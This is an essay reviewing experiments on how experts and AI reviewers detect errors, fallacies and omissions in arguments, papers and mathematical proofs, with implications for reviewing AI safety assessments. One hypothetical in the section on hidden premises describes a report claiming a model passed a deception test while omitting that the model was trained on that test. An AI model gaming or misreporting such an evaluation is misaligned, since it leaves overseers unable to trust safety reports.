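Recognising an inconsistency doesn't always lead people to fix it. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They answered 62% of the pairs inconsistently, counting even a one-point difference as inconsistent. When they got a second chance, they reduced the inconsistency in 63% of those pairs and eliminated it in 46%. Some admitted that their answers were inconsistent but still left them unchanged.

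People who saw both cases on one screen reduced their overall inconsistency by 38%, compared with 23% for those who saw them on separate screens. Readers of a long report are closer to the second group, since conflicting claims may be fifty pages apart.

Consistency is also a limited standard, because a set of judgments can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

### How scientists judged arguments in a scientific text

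Experts will judge the arguments in alignment research, so it matters whether training changes how people judge arguments. A chapter of *Fostering Students' Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature* (von der Mühlen, 2018) reports a 2016 study that compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 scientists. Eight of the scientists had doctorates in psychology and 12 were close to finishing one.

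Participants read two texts about smoking, each just under 400 words and divided into 22 statements. In each text, the researchers had weakened five statements with a common fallacy. One of these was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. Participants marked each statement as plausible or implausible, and were told to ignore their own opinions and judge only whether the reasons supported the claims.

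| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Weak statements correctly rejected | 58% | 76% |
| Strong statements correctly accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 81% |
| Average time per statement | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Judgments based on whether the reasons supported the claim | 12% | 47% |
| Judgments based on intuition | 44% | 27% |

The difference on strong statements could be due to chance. The averages in the table give a d-prime (the measure of discrimination from the short reasoning problems) of about 1.1 for the students and 1.7 for the scientists.

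At these rates, a typical student and a typical scientist would each reject about six of the 22 statements, so the scientists' advantage did not come simply from being stricter. More than half of the student's rejections would be mistakes, compared with about 40% of the scientist's. The scientist would also miss one of the five fallacies. Even a scientist's objection was therefore far from proof that a statement was flawed.

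Participants thought aloud while reading one of the texts. One student said of the nicotine sentence, "I don't know why, but that just doesn't sound plausible to me." A scientist pointed out that "sensitive" and "susceptible" mean basically the same thing, so the reason didn't support the claim. These differences in approach partly explained why the scientists were more accurate.

Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, notes that the scientists may have been more motivated than the students, or that people who are good at judging arguments may be more likely to become scientists. The scientists also earned €25 an hour, while the students got €8 or course credit. But at least some of the skill can be taught. In a later experiment, von der Mühlen taught students about common fallacies and how to assess an argument, and they improved more than students who practised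 speed reading.

The scientists read about their own field, so the results don't show how well they would do outside it. Each fallacy also fitted into a single sentence, and the researchers told participants not to look for conflicts with earlier passages, so the task left out the errors that are probably hardest to find in long arguments.

Von der Mühlen's dissertation also suggests that scientists don't always read this carefully. In a companion study, scientists judged the credibility of several scientific texts. They relied mainly on information about the source when they had a time limit, and looked more closely at the arguments only when they didn't.

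### Fallacies in support of a welcome conclusion

People can also favour an argument because they like its conclusion, so myside bias affects how they judge arguments as well as how they produce them. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) measured this bias by asking 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. The scale ran from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). They told participants to be objective and think only about the quality of the justification.

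Most participants thought most of the fallacies were poor, but they rated those that supported their own attitudes more favourably (2.63 on average) than those that opposed them (1.98). They found personal attacks the easiest to recognise as weak. They had the most trouble with slippery-slope arguments and with appeals to ignorance, which treat a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

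Marin and colleagues also measured what they call cognitive sophistication, which combines skill in scientific reasoning, willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, low reliance on intuition, and the ability to resist tempting wrong answers like the 10-cent ball. On average, attitudes explained 21.0% of the variation in ratings, and sophistication explained another 7.4%.

Marin and colleagues found no sign that sophisticated people are more biased. Some psychologists suspect they are, because sophistication makes people better at defending what they already think. Sophisticated participants gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides, and the link was much stronger for fallacies that supported their own views (a correlation of −0.39) than for those that opposed them (−0.11). The researchers warn that their instructions to be objective may have contributed to this result,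 and that most evidence of sophisticated people being more biased comes from the United States. Because the study used good arguments only as filler, it can't show whether sophisticated people are better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just rate all arguments lower.

### Whether the argumentative theory predicts this pattern

Mercier and Sperber can reply that people should be stricter with unwelcome conclusions, since in their theory listeners check new claims against what they already believe. Someone who accepts an argument for a view she already holds changes her beliefs little, so she risks little by not checking it. Accepting an argument against her view would mean giving up a belief, so she looks for flaws.

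A study by Hoeken and van Vugt (2014), which von der Mühlen describes, fits this reply well. They gave participants a claim to defend in a debate. Participants checked whether an analogy was apt or an expert reliable when the argument went against their claim, but not when the argument supported it.

The ratings of political arguments fit less well with the idea that people examine unwelcome arguments more carefully. If they did, the gap between their ratings of good and bad arguments should have been wider when they disagreed with the conclusion, but in the 2024 study it was about the same. Participants seem to have given lower ratings to all arguments for the other side, without telling good ones from bad any better.

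The reply also explains too little about arguments for conclusions people like. Under the theory, people don't each need to examine arguments for their own side, because in a discussion someone on the other side will. But the theory gives no reason to expect that scrutiny when everyone hopes for the same conclusion.

### When reviewers hope the result is true

Suppose a safety team has worked for months towards releasing its company's new model and then receives an argument that the model is safe to release. A flaw would mean months more work. If the team's members judge this argument as the Finnish participants judged fallacies, they will be most lenient with the conclusion that the model is safe, which would do the most harm if wrong.

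The comparison isn't exact. People have often held their political opinions for years, but a reviewer may have no settled opinion about a new safety method. Someone can also hope a model is safe while believing it probably isn't. None of these experiments separates hope from belief, so we can't tell from them how much hope alone would distort a reviewer's judgment. But the debaters in Hoeken and van Vugt's study were lenient with arguments for a claim they had only been asked to defend, which suggests that a reviewer's role could have a similar effect.

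Asking reviewers to be objective is unlikely to be enough, since the Finnish participants were told to be objective and were still lenient with fallacies whose conclusions they liked. Choosing reviewers who are good at scientific reasoning should help more, because participants with that skill were less lenient with these fallacies in particular. Outsiders may also help. The researchers who ran the moral-consistency experiments recommend asking other people to scrutinise one's views, according to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025).

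The political studies suggest that it helps to choose outsiders who doubt the conclusion. If belief raises or lowers all ratings by about the same amount, averaging the ratings of a believer and a sceptic should cancel most of the effect of belief and keep the difference between good and bad arguments. Averaging the ratings of two believers would not correct for belief, even if they worked independently.

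## Experiments with errors planted in research papers

The longest texts in those experiments were about 400 words long. Research papers are several times as long, and medical journals have tested how well experts judge them. Editors planted errors in a paper, sent it to the journal's reviewers and counted how many of the errors the reviewers reported. These are the closest controlled tests of experts judging full-length work, although the main ones are around twenty years old or more.

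### A trial that never took place

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake paper about a clinical trial in which the drug propranolol supposedly relieved migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to the 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal and received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation about publication.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
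|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Averaged over all of these reviewers, the detection rate for major errors was about 34%.

Most of the reviewers (68%) also failed to notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. About 65 did notice, so at least 50 of the 117 who recommended rejection must have done so for other reasons. Those reviewers reached the right verdict, but they might have approved a paper whose only fault was that its conclusions didn't follow from its results.

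### The BMJ experiments

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

If every reviewer had been 25% likely to find each weakness, only about 10% would have found none. So some reviewers were probably much worse than the average suggests.

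The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviewers would find more errors if they didn't know who the authors were, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither changed how many errors they found. But reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), so hiding the names may have made them more lenient.

The largest of these experiments also took place at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, used three published papers, each reporting a trial of a different way of organising clinical work. They chose this subject because it applies to all areas of health care, so reviewers would not need a particular specialty. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. The reviewers knew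 they were taking part in a study and spent roughly two hours on each paper.

The full results appeared four years later in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. Those who went on to the second and third papers found 2.71 (30%) and 3.0 (33%). This small rise is not good evidence that practice helped, because two-thirds of the reviewers received training after the first paper and weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

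Reviewers were best at catching biased randomisation. A randomised trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, since otherwise the healthier patients may end up in one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper caught this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because judging context takes knowledge from outside the paper, whereas every reviewer of clinical trials learns to check the randomisation.

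Newer studies have not replaced these figures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, still reports that human reviewers find a quarter to a third of planted errors.

### Right verdicts from incomplete reviews

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for the BMJ without knowing it was part of an experiment. She listed three "fatal flaws" and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review, but they never asked. She suspects many other reviewers did much the same, and Schroter and colleagues accept that some may have stopped once they found enough to condemn the paper.

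This can explain only part of the low detection rates. Reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision had not decided to reject the paper, so they had no such reason to stop, yet they reported fewer errors than those who rejected it. In the migraine experiment, the 67 reviewers who asked for revisions were supposed to tell the authors what to fix, but they mentioned only 30% of the major errors.

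Greenhalgh's more basic complaint is that the BMJ treated reviewing as a search for errors, when its real purpose is interpretation and judgment. On that view, a reviewer's recommendation matters more than the number of errors they find, and the reviewers did better on their recommendations. Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers should be rejected, and most reviewers recommended rejection.

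However, papers with nine major errors are unusually easy to reject for a good reason. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, she will find at least one of the nine 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹). If the paper has only one major error, she will find it 30% of the time. A safety argument that experienced researchers have already checked is more likely to contain one serious flaw than nine.

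It is also hard to judge the reviewers' skill from these rejections, because nobody sent them the original versions. A reviewer who rejected everything would have been right all three times. To measure how well reviewers distinguished flawed papers from sound ones, the researchers would have needed to give some reviewers the papers without the planted errors and see how many they rejected.

### What training changed

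After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop and sent another a self-study package. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A third group had no training.

Two to three months later, the self-study group found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors in the second paper and the workshop group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers, so training helped reviewers find about one more error. On the third paper, about six months after that, the self-study group found 3.37 errors, the workshop group 3.18 and the untrained reviewers 2.71. After the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start, these differences could have been due to chance.

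The self-study package seems to have had a more lasting effect on how strict reviewers were than on how many errors they found. In the self-study group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of untrained reviewers. Strictness was appropriate for these papers, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the trained reviewers would also have rejected more good ones.

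Most participants, including about four in five workshop attendees, expected the training to improve their reviews. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the improvement was too slight to recommend the training.

Later research has reached broadly similar conclusions. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise looks more promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, includes two trials in which this improved the final manuscript, although both took place at the same journal.

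A short course on fallacies helped von der Mühlen's students. But reviewers of a clinical trial often have to compare statements from different parts of a paper, and a day's training may help less with that.

### Positive results and missed errors

Expert reviewers also look less hard at the kind of results journals like to publish. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper. The versions were the same except that the trial had a positive result in one and found no difference between the treatments in the other.

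Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication and rated its methods higher, although the methods were identical.

The reviewers may have expected a paper with a positive result to be better, without caring whether the treatment worked. That would differ slightly from the Finnish participants' leniency towards fallacies they agreed with. But Emerson's result still extends the concern about safety teams to trained reviewers reading whole papers. A team that expects a sound safety assessment to conclude that the model is safe may find fewer errors in an assessment that reaches that conclusion.

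### Errors that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the errors that editors planted may differ from those that authors make. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* by using a published heart study that was already full of contradictions. For example, it reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group.

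The researchers asked 260 people to look for such discrepancies in the tables and figures. On average, participants found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% found none. Most participants (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was found most often.

These participants were less expert and less thorough than the BMJ's reviewers. Half were medical students, and the median participant spent 20 minutes. But those who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes still found only 11.5% of the errors. Only 30% of all participants said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables, as the researchers had asked.

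When the researchers then showed them all the problems, the participants had little trouble recognising them. Of those who gave an opinion, only 22% thought the study's conclusion was correct. As with the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can confirm the error in the impossible percentage within seconds once it is pointed out, but it is hard to pick out from hundreds of correct numbers. People who judge long arguments therefore need to find possible flaws as well as recognise real ones, and the short experiments mostly tested the second ability.

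### Errors of omission

Some errors leave nothing in the text for a reader to spot. Much of the recent evidence on such errors comes from AI reviewers, which researchers can test on far more errors than human volunteers would tolerate.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. In a first attempt, the errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

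The best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions. One removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion, along with its details of pre-registration (a public record of a study's plan, made in advance). Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked.

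Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, which affects how surprising it is that all seven misses were. If deletions were no harder to find than other errors, this would happen less than 1% of the time with 50 deletions and about 20% of the time with 80. He also used an AI model to decide which errors each system had found, and checked only some of its decisions. The systems date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

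A more controlled test supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI systems write from doctors' conversations with patients. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a good note and a copy containing one error, and asked AI judges to score them against the transcript. When the error was added or altered text, the judges gave the faulty copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

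Rewording the instructions did not help much. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. Fox and colleagues suggest that this works because a list gives the judge specific things to check, which the question "is anything missing?" does not. The better of their two methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and co-authors in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians know from experience what belongs in a medical record, and that knowledge may serve the same purpose as the list.

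### Why a deletion resembles a hidden premise

A deletion resembles a hidden premise because an argument can have a gap even when every sentence in it is true. To notice the gap, the reader has to think of what is missing. Suppose a paper reports that a new model passed a test for deception but leaves out that the developers had trained the model on that test. A reader could check every number in the paper and still miss the problem unless she thought to ask whether the model had been trained on the test.

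In such cases, judging an argument includes some of the work of producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which AI models tried to correct lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. One small model removed 71% of the wrong answers that the researchers had inserted but restored only 10% of the right answers they had deleted. To restore a missing answer, the model had to come up with it. A larger model restored more, but only by also adding many wrong answers, so it was freer with its suggestions but not much better at judging what was missing.

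The likeness between deletions and hidden premises has limits:

- **Someone once wrote the deleted sentence.** Its absence is often easy to predict, because journals and checklists specify what authors should report. Nobody may ever have written down a hidden premise, and its own author may be unaware of it.
- **The argument may be sound despite the deletion.** The psychologists whose sentence Litvak removed had presumably calculated their measure properly, and could have explained how if a reviewer had asked. A hidden premise does the most damage when it is false, and then the reader has to work out that it is false as well as that it is missing.
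- **Readers may share the hidden premise.** A reviewer who accepts the theory behind all ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example will not feel that anything is missing.

Deletions are therefore probably easier to catch. A reviewer could find most of them with a good checklist, but it is hard to write a checklist for assumptions that nobody in a field has noticed.

### Subtle errors and faulty reasoning

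AI reviewers now find many errors that are small but visible. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle error might be a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, or a figure that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

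The models did worse when finding an error required information from outside the paper. In the astrophysics papers, a system that looked up and read the cited works found 47% of the errors in how the papers described those works, while no other system found more than 27%. This system had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the other models' training had already covered that literature. The BMJ's reviewers also did poorly on errors that involved context.

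How a reviewer reads a paper affects how well they find faulty reasoning more than how well they find mathematical errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues compared a model that reviewed a whole paper in one go with a system that worked through it passage by passage, checking each one against a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. The system found 68% of the planted reasoning errors, compared with 37% for the single-pass model. The gains were smaller for mathematical errors. The summary presumably helped because a faulty inference often depends on something stated pages earlier.

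Less capable systems still do badly on this kind of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error that altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system, which used a much smaller model than the leading ones, found only 27% of the errors. Some of the errors missing from its final review appeared in its working log, so AI reviewers too can notice an error without reporting it.

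Planting subtle errors is difficult. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of the errors they had planted and judged only 33 to be clearly valid. A reviewer who did not flag one of the other seven may have been right, and counting such cases as misses makes detection rates look too low.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

A reviewer can raise her detection rate by objecting to more things, so the rate means little without a count of false alarms. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other 441 comments probably identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked how many. He notes that systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments.

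Some studies of AI reviewers count false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked all 316 mistakes that an AI system claimed to have found in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The same system found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their reviewers clean copies and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. The experiments with human reviewers at medical journals give no comparable figures because the researchers counted only the objections that matched planted errors.

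These experiments also leave largely unmeasured how the time needed to check a paper compares with the time needed to produce it. The BMJ's reviewers spent two hours checking, far less than it takes to run a clinical trial and write it up. But they missed about 70% of the major errors, and nobody measured how long they would have needed to find them.

The studies also don't compare how well the same people judge research and produce it. Researchers could do this by asking reviewers to design a trial and checking whether they avoid the errors they missed in someone else's. A reviewer who overlooks a biased method of randomisation might never use one herself. If that were common, experts would be better at producing sound work than at judging it, which is the opposite of what plans for automated alignment research assume.

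## How experts have checked long proofs

A mathematical proof is valid only if every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or known results. This is a stricter standard than in medicine, where doctors can disagree about how much a weakness in a clinical trial matters. But a proof can also run to hundreds of pages and take years of training to read. If experts miss errors in proofs, the cause can't be the lack of a right answer, so proofs help to separate that problem from the difficulty of judging a long argument.

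### How mathematicians read short proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they read six short arguments on a screen. Participants took as long as they liked, then judged whether each argument was a valid proof.

Three of the arguments had clear mistakes. One, only nine lines long, was supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. It relied on the claim that any number with this remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three arguments. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases, about as often as they would have by guessing.

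The mathematicians did much better than medical reviewers did with planted errors. But they were reading a few lines and only had to give a verdict, so the result doesn't show that they all found the mistake.

They also disagreed about the other three arguments, rejecting them in 18 of 36 judgments. Five of the 12 rejected a proof from an earlier study by the mathematicians Selden and Selden, who considered it plainly valid. One objected that the steps were in the wrong order.

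Another argument concerned the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. It went straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n", which is correct only because 3 is prime. The same step fails for 4, which divides 6 × 6 but not 6. The argument did not state that it relied on 3 being prime. Seven mathematicians rejected it and five accepted it. They all presumably knew the fact about primes, so they probably disagreed about whether the argument could leave it out.

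The eye movements suggest how experts look for such premises. Mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines about 50% more often than students did, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the nine-line argument, they did this especially where a step needed a reason the author hadn't given. Students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas.

Inglis and Alcock found no sign that mathematicians skim a proof for its overall structure before checking the details, though some say they do. One participant said she usually skimmed first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later eye-tracking study, found no skimming of whole research papers either. Reading line by line is a good way to catch a step that doesn't follow from the one before, but less clearly a good way to catch a conflict between two steps that are many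 pages apart and fine separately.

### Disagreement about what an author may leave out

Experts might disagree about a proof because some missed a problem that others saw. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013) by asking 109 research mathematicians to evaluate a short argument from undergraduate calculus.

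The argument was meant to show that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x, plus a constant. It started from the usual formula for integrating a power of x, which works for every power except −1, and took the limit as the power approaches −1. This requires swapping the order of integrating and taking the limit. The swap is valid in this case but not in general, and the argument included no justification for it.

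*How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports that 80 of the mathematicians (73%) judged the argument invalid and 29 judged it valid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

The researchers then told everyone about the swap. More than 80% of both the applied and the pure mathematicians thought it was reasonable to criticize the swap, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument still didn't think the swap made it invalid. So most of them had a different standard for how much an author must justify, and had not simply overlooked the problem.

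Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but knew that colleagues might see these differently.

Even so, the experiments show that an agreed standard of validity doesn't determine which premises an author may leave unstated. Experts can disagree about this even in elementary calculus, where they all know the missing premise and can easily check it.

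### How mathematicians check a step they doubt

Mathematicians often check a doubtful step without fully proving it. In an experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, eight mathematicians judged several arguments and were unsure about a step on 77 occasions. They worked out a full proof on only 15 of these. More often they sketched how a proof might go (33 occasions) or tried examples (19), sometimes only one.

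In a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed for journals, 43% agreed that they commonly check a doubtful step in a proof with one or more well-chosen examples and then read on, while 28% disagreed.

Testing a claim on a few examples saves a lot of time, and experts are often good at choosing them, but a false claim can still pass. A referee who tried the false claim about remainders on 5, 13 and 17 would find that it held every time, and would have to try 9 or 21 to see the problem.

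### Four cases of errors or doubts that lasted for years

The experiments used short arguments, so the best evidence about harder ones comes from history. Two of the four cases below are papers by the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky.

| Argument | Length | Who had checked or studied it | How long the error or doubt lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem | 8 pages | Mathematicians at the journal and elsewhere | 11 years (1879–1890) | Heawood found a map on which the method failed |
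| Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture | About 300 pages, plus computer code and data | 12 referees | 16 years (1998–2014) | A computer-checked proof |
| Voevodsky on presheaves with transfers | About 50 pages | Several groups of specialists | About 7 years, from 1993 | Voevodsky found the error while lecturing on the paper |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky on infinity-groupoids | Under 20 pages | Both authors, again, after a colleague's challenge | About 25 years, to 2013 | Voevodsky accepted the colleague's counterexample |
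| Gödel's ontological argument | A page or two | Logicians and philosophers | 43 years (1970–2013) | An automated theorem prover |

**Kempe.** The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. In his argument, Alfred Kempe removed a country with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries, for example turning the red countries green and the green ones red.

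When the country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap is valid by itself, so someone who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. But the first can change the chain that the second relies on, and two adjacent countries may end up the same colour.

The journal even printed a note in which one of its editors, William Story, filled in some cases that Kempe had skipped. Percy Heawood found Kempe's error 11 years later. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. Most people believed the conclusion, so they may have had less reason to look for a flaw, as with the believable syllogisms in the short experiments.

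In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It depended on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years the referees were 99% certain that it was correct, but they could not check all the calculations, and the editor told Hales that they had run out of energy.

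The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had begun a project called Flyspeck to check it with *proof assistants*, programs that accept a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic. The team finished in 2014. It had corrected a number of errors in the original text but confirmed the theorem.

The referees' overall judgment was therefore right, although they could not reach the certainty that mathematicians expect. Checking the proof was also no easier than producing it. Hales and Ferguson spent about six years on the proof, whereas the referees spent four years without settling whether it was correct, and Flyspeck took a larger team about 11 years.

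Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. By his own account, several groups of mathematicians had studied and used his 1993 paper on presheaves with transfers without noticing that a key lemma was wrong. He found the mistake himself around 2000. According to Nautilus, he proved the same important theorems in a different way.

His other error was more serious because the main result was false. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the result could not be true, but he didn't identify the faulty step. Voevodsky and his co-author Mikhail Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. For 15 years Voevodsky assumed the mistake was Simpson's. This looks like the self-other gap in an expert, since he was readier to doubt a colleague's argument than his own.

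Voevodsky thought that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen, writing about peer review in mathematics, cites research showing that mathematicians who read a paper to use it look for passages that might help with their own work, rather than reading from start to end. Very few people may have checked a paper that has hundreds of such readers.

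Voevodsky's worries went beyond his own papers. Urban (2014), in *formal proofs*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, notes that Voevodsky described several faulty proofs and contradictory theorems in his field that nobody had resolved for some time. He became a leading advocate of proof assistants. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes how he spent 15 minutes on a train writing a definition in Coq, a proof assistant, to persuade a colleague that it was easy.

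Mathematicians can also disagree for decades when everyone knows a proof is in doubt. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, describe a dispute among Italian geometers over whether a series of supposed proofs was correct. It continued in print from 1921 to 1949.

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down an attempted proof, a page or two long, that there must exist a God-like being, meaning one with every "positive" property. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo ran it through an automated prover called LEO-II, which derived a contradiction from Gödel's assumptions.

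The trouble comes from his definition of an essence. A property is an essence of a thing if anything with that property must also have all of the thing's other properties. Gödel left out the requirement that the thing itself has the property. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Take the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it is trivially true that anything with this property has every other property too. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
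2. Gödel defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.
3. He assumed that necessary existence is a positive property, and his other assumptions imply that any positive property could belong to something. So there could be a thing that exists necessarily.
4. If there were such a thing, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

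The logician Dana Scott had included the missing requirement in his version of the argument, which is consistent. Philosophers had studied and criticised both versions without noticing that the omission made Gödel's inconsistent. Readers may have supplied the requirement without thinking, because it seems obvious that a thing must have its own essence. In earlier experiments, AI reviewers had particular trouble noticing deletions, and this case suggests that human experts can miss omissions too.

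Kempe's and Gödel's arguments were both short enough to read in an hour, so length can't be the only reason experts miss errors for years. To find the errors, Kempe's readers had to see how two steps affected each other, and Gödel's had to notice an unintended consequence of a definition.

### How common such errors are

These cases show that errors can survive years of expert reading, but not how often they do. People remember them because the arguments were famous and the problems lasted so long. Errors that a referee catches within a week are rarely remembered, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

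Estimates of how often published proofs contain errors are rough. According to Weber and colleagues, Davis estimated in 1972 that half of published proofs contain errors, and Grcar found in 2013 that mathematics papers were not significantly less likely than those in other fields to need published corrections. Voevodsky's two errors were in a body of about 60 papers, but this is one author's record and includes only the errors that were discovered.

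A theorem can also be true even if its proof contains errors. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, would take more than 10,000 pages to write out in full. Michael Aschbacher, who helped complete it, is certain it contains undetected mistakes but still considers the theorem proven. He can reasonably expect specialists to repair most local mistakes. Readers might likewise be able to trust a safety assessment that contains small mistakes, but only if they can tell which mistakes are small.

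### Expert checking in the First Proof exercise

Mathematicians now also have to check proofs written by AI systems. In February 2026, a group of them began First Proof, an exercise in which AI systems try to solve problems from the mathematicians' own unpublished research. The contributors already have solutions, so the judges have something to compare the AI proofs with.

The first round had ten problems and no formal grading. OpenAI published its model's attempts on 14 February and initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company came to believe the proof was wrong, as it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February. It still thought at least five of its other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

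The error in problem 2 lasted less than a week, compared with 11 years for Kempe's. Many experts were checking the same few proofs at once and could compare them with the organisers' solutions, so the exercise is a poor guide to how quickly someone would find an error in an ordinary paper. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to vet.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers recruited 30 expert referees. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems with no more than minor errors.

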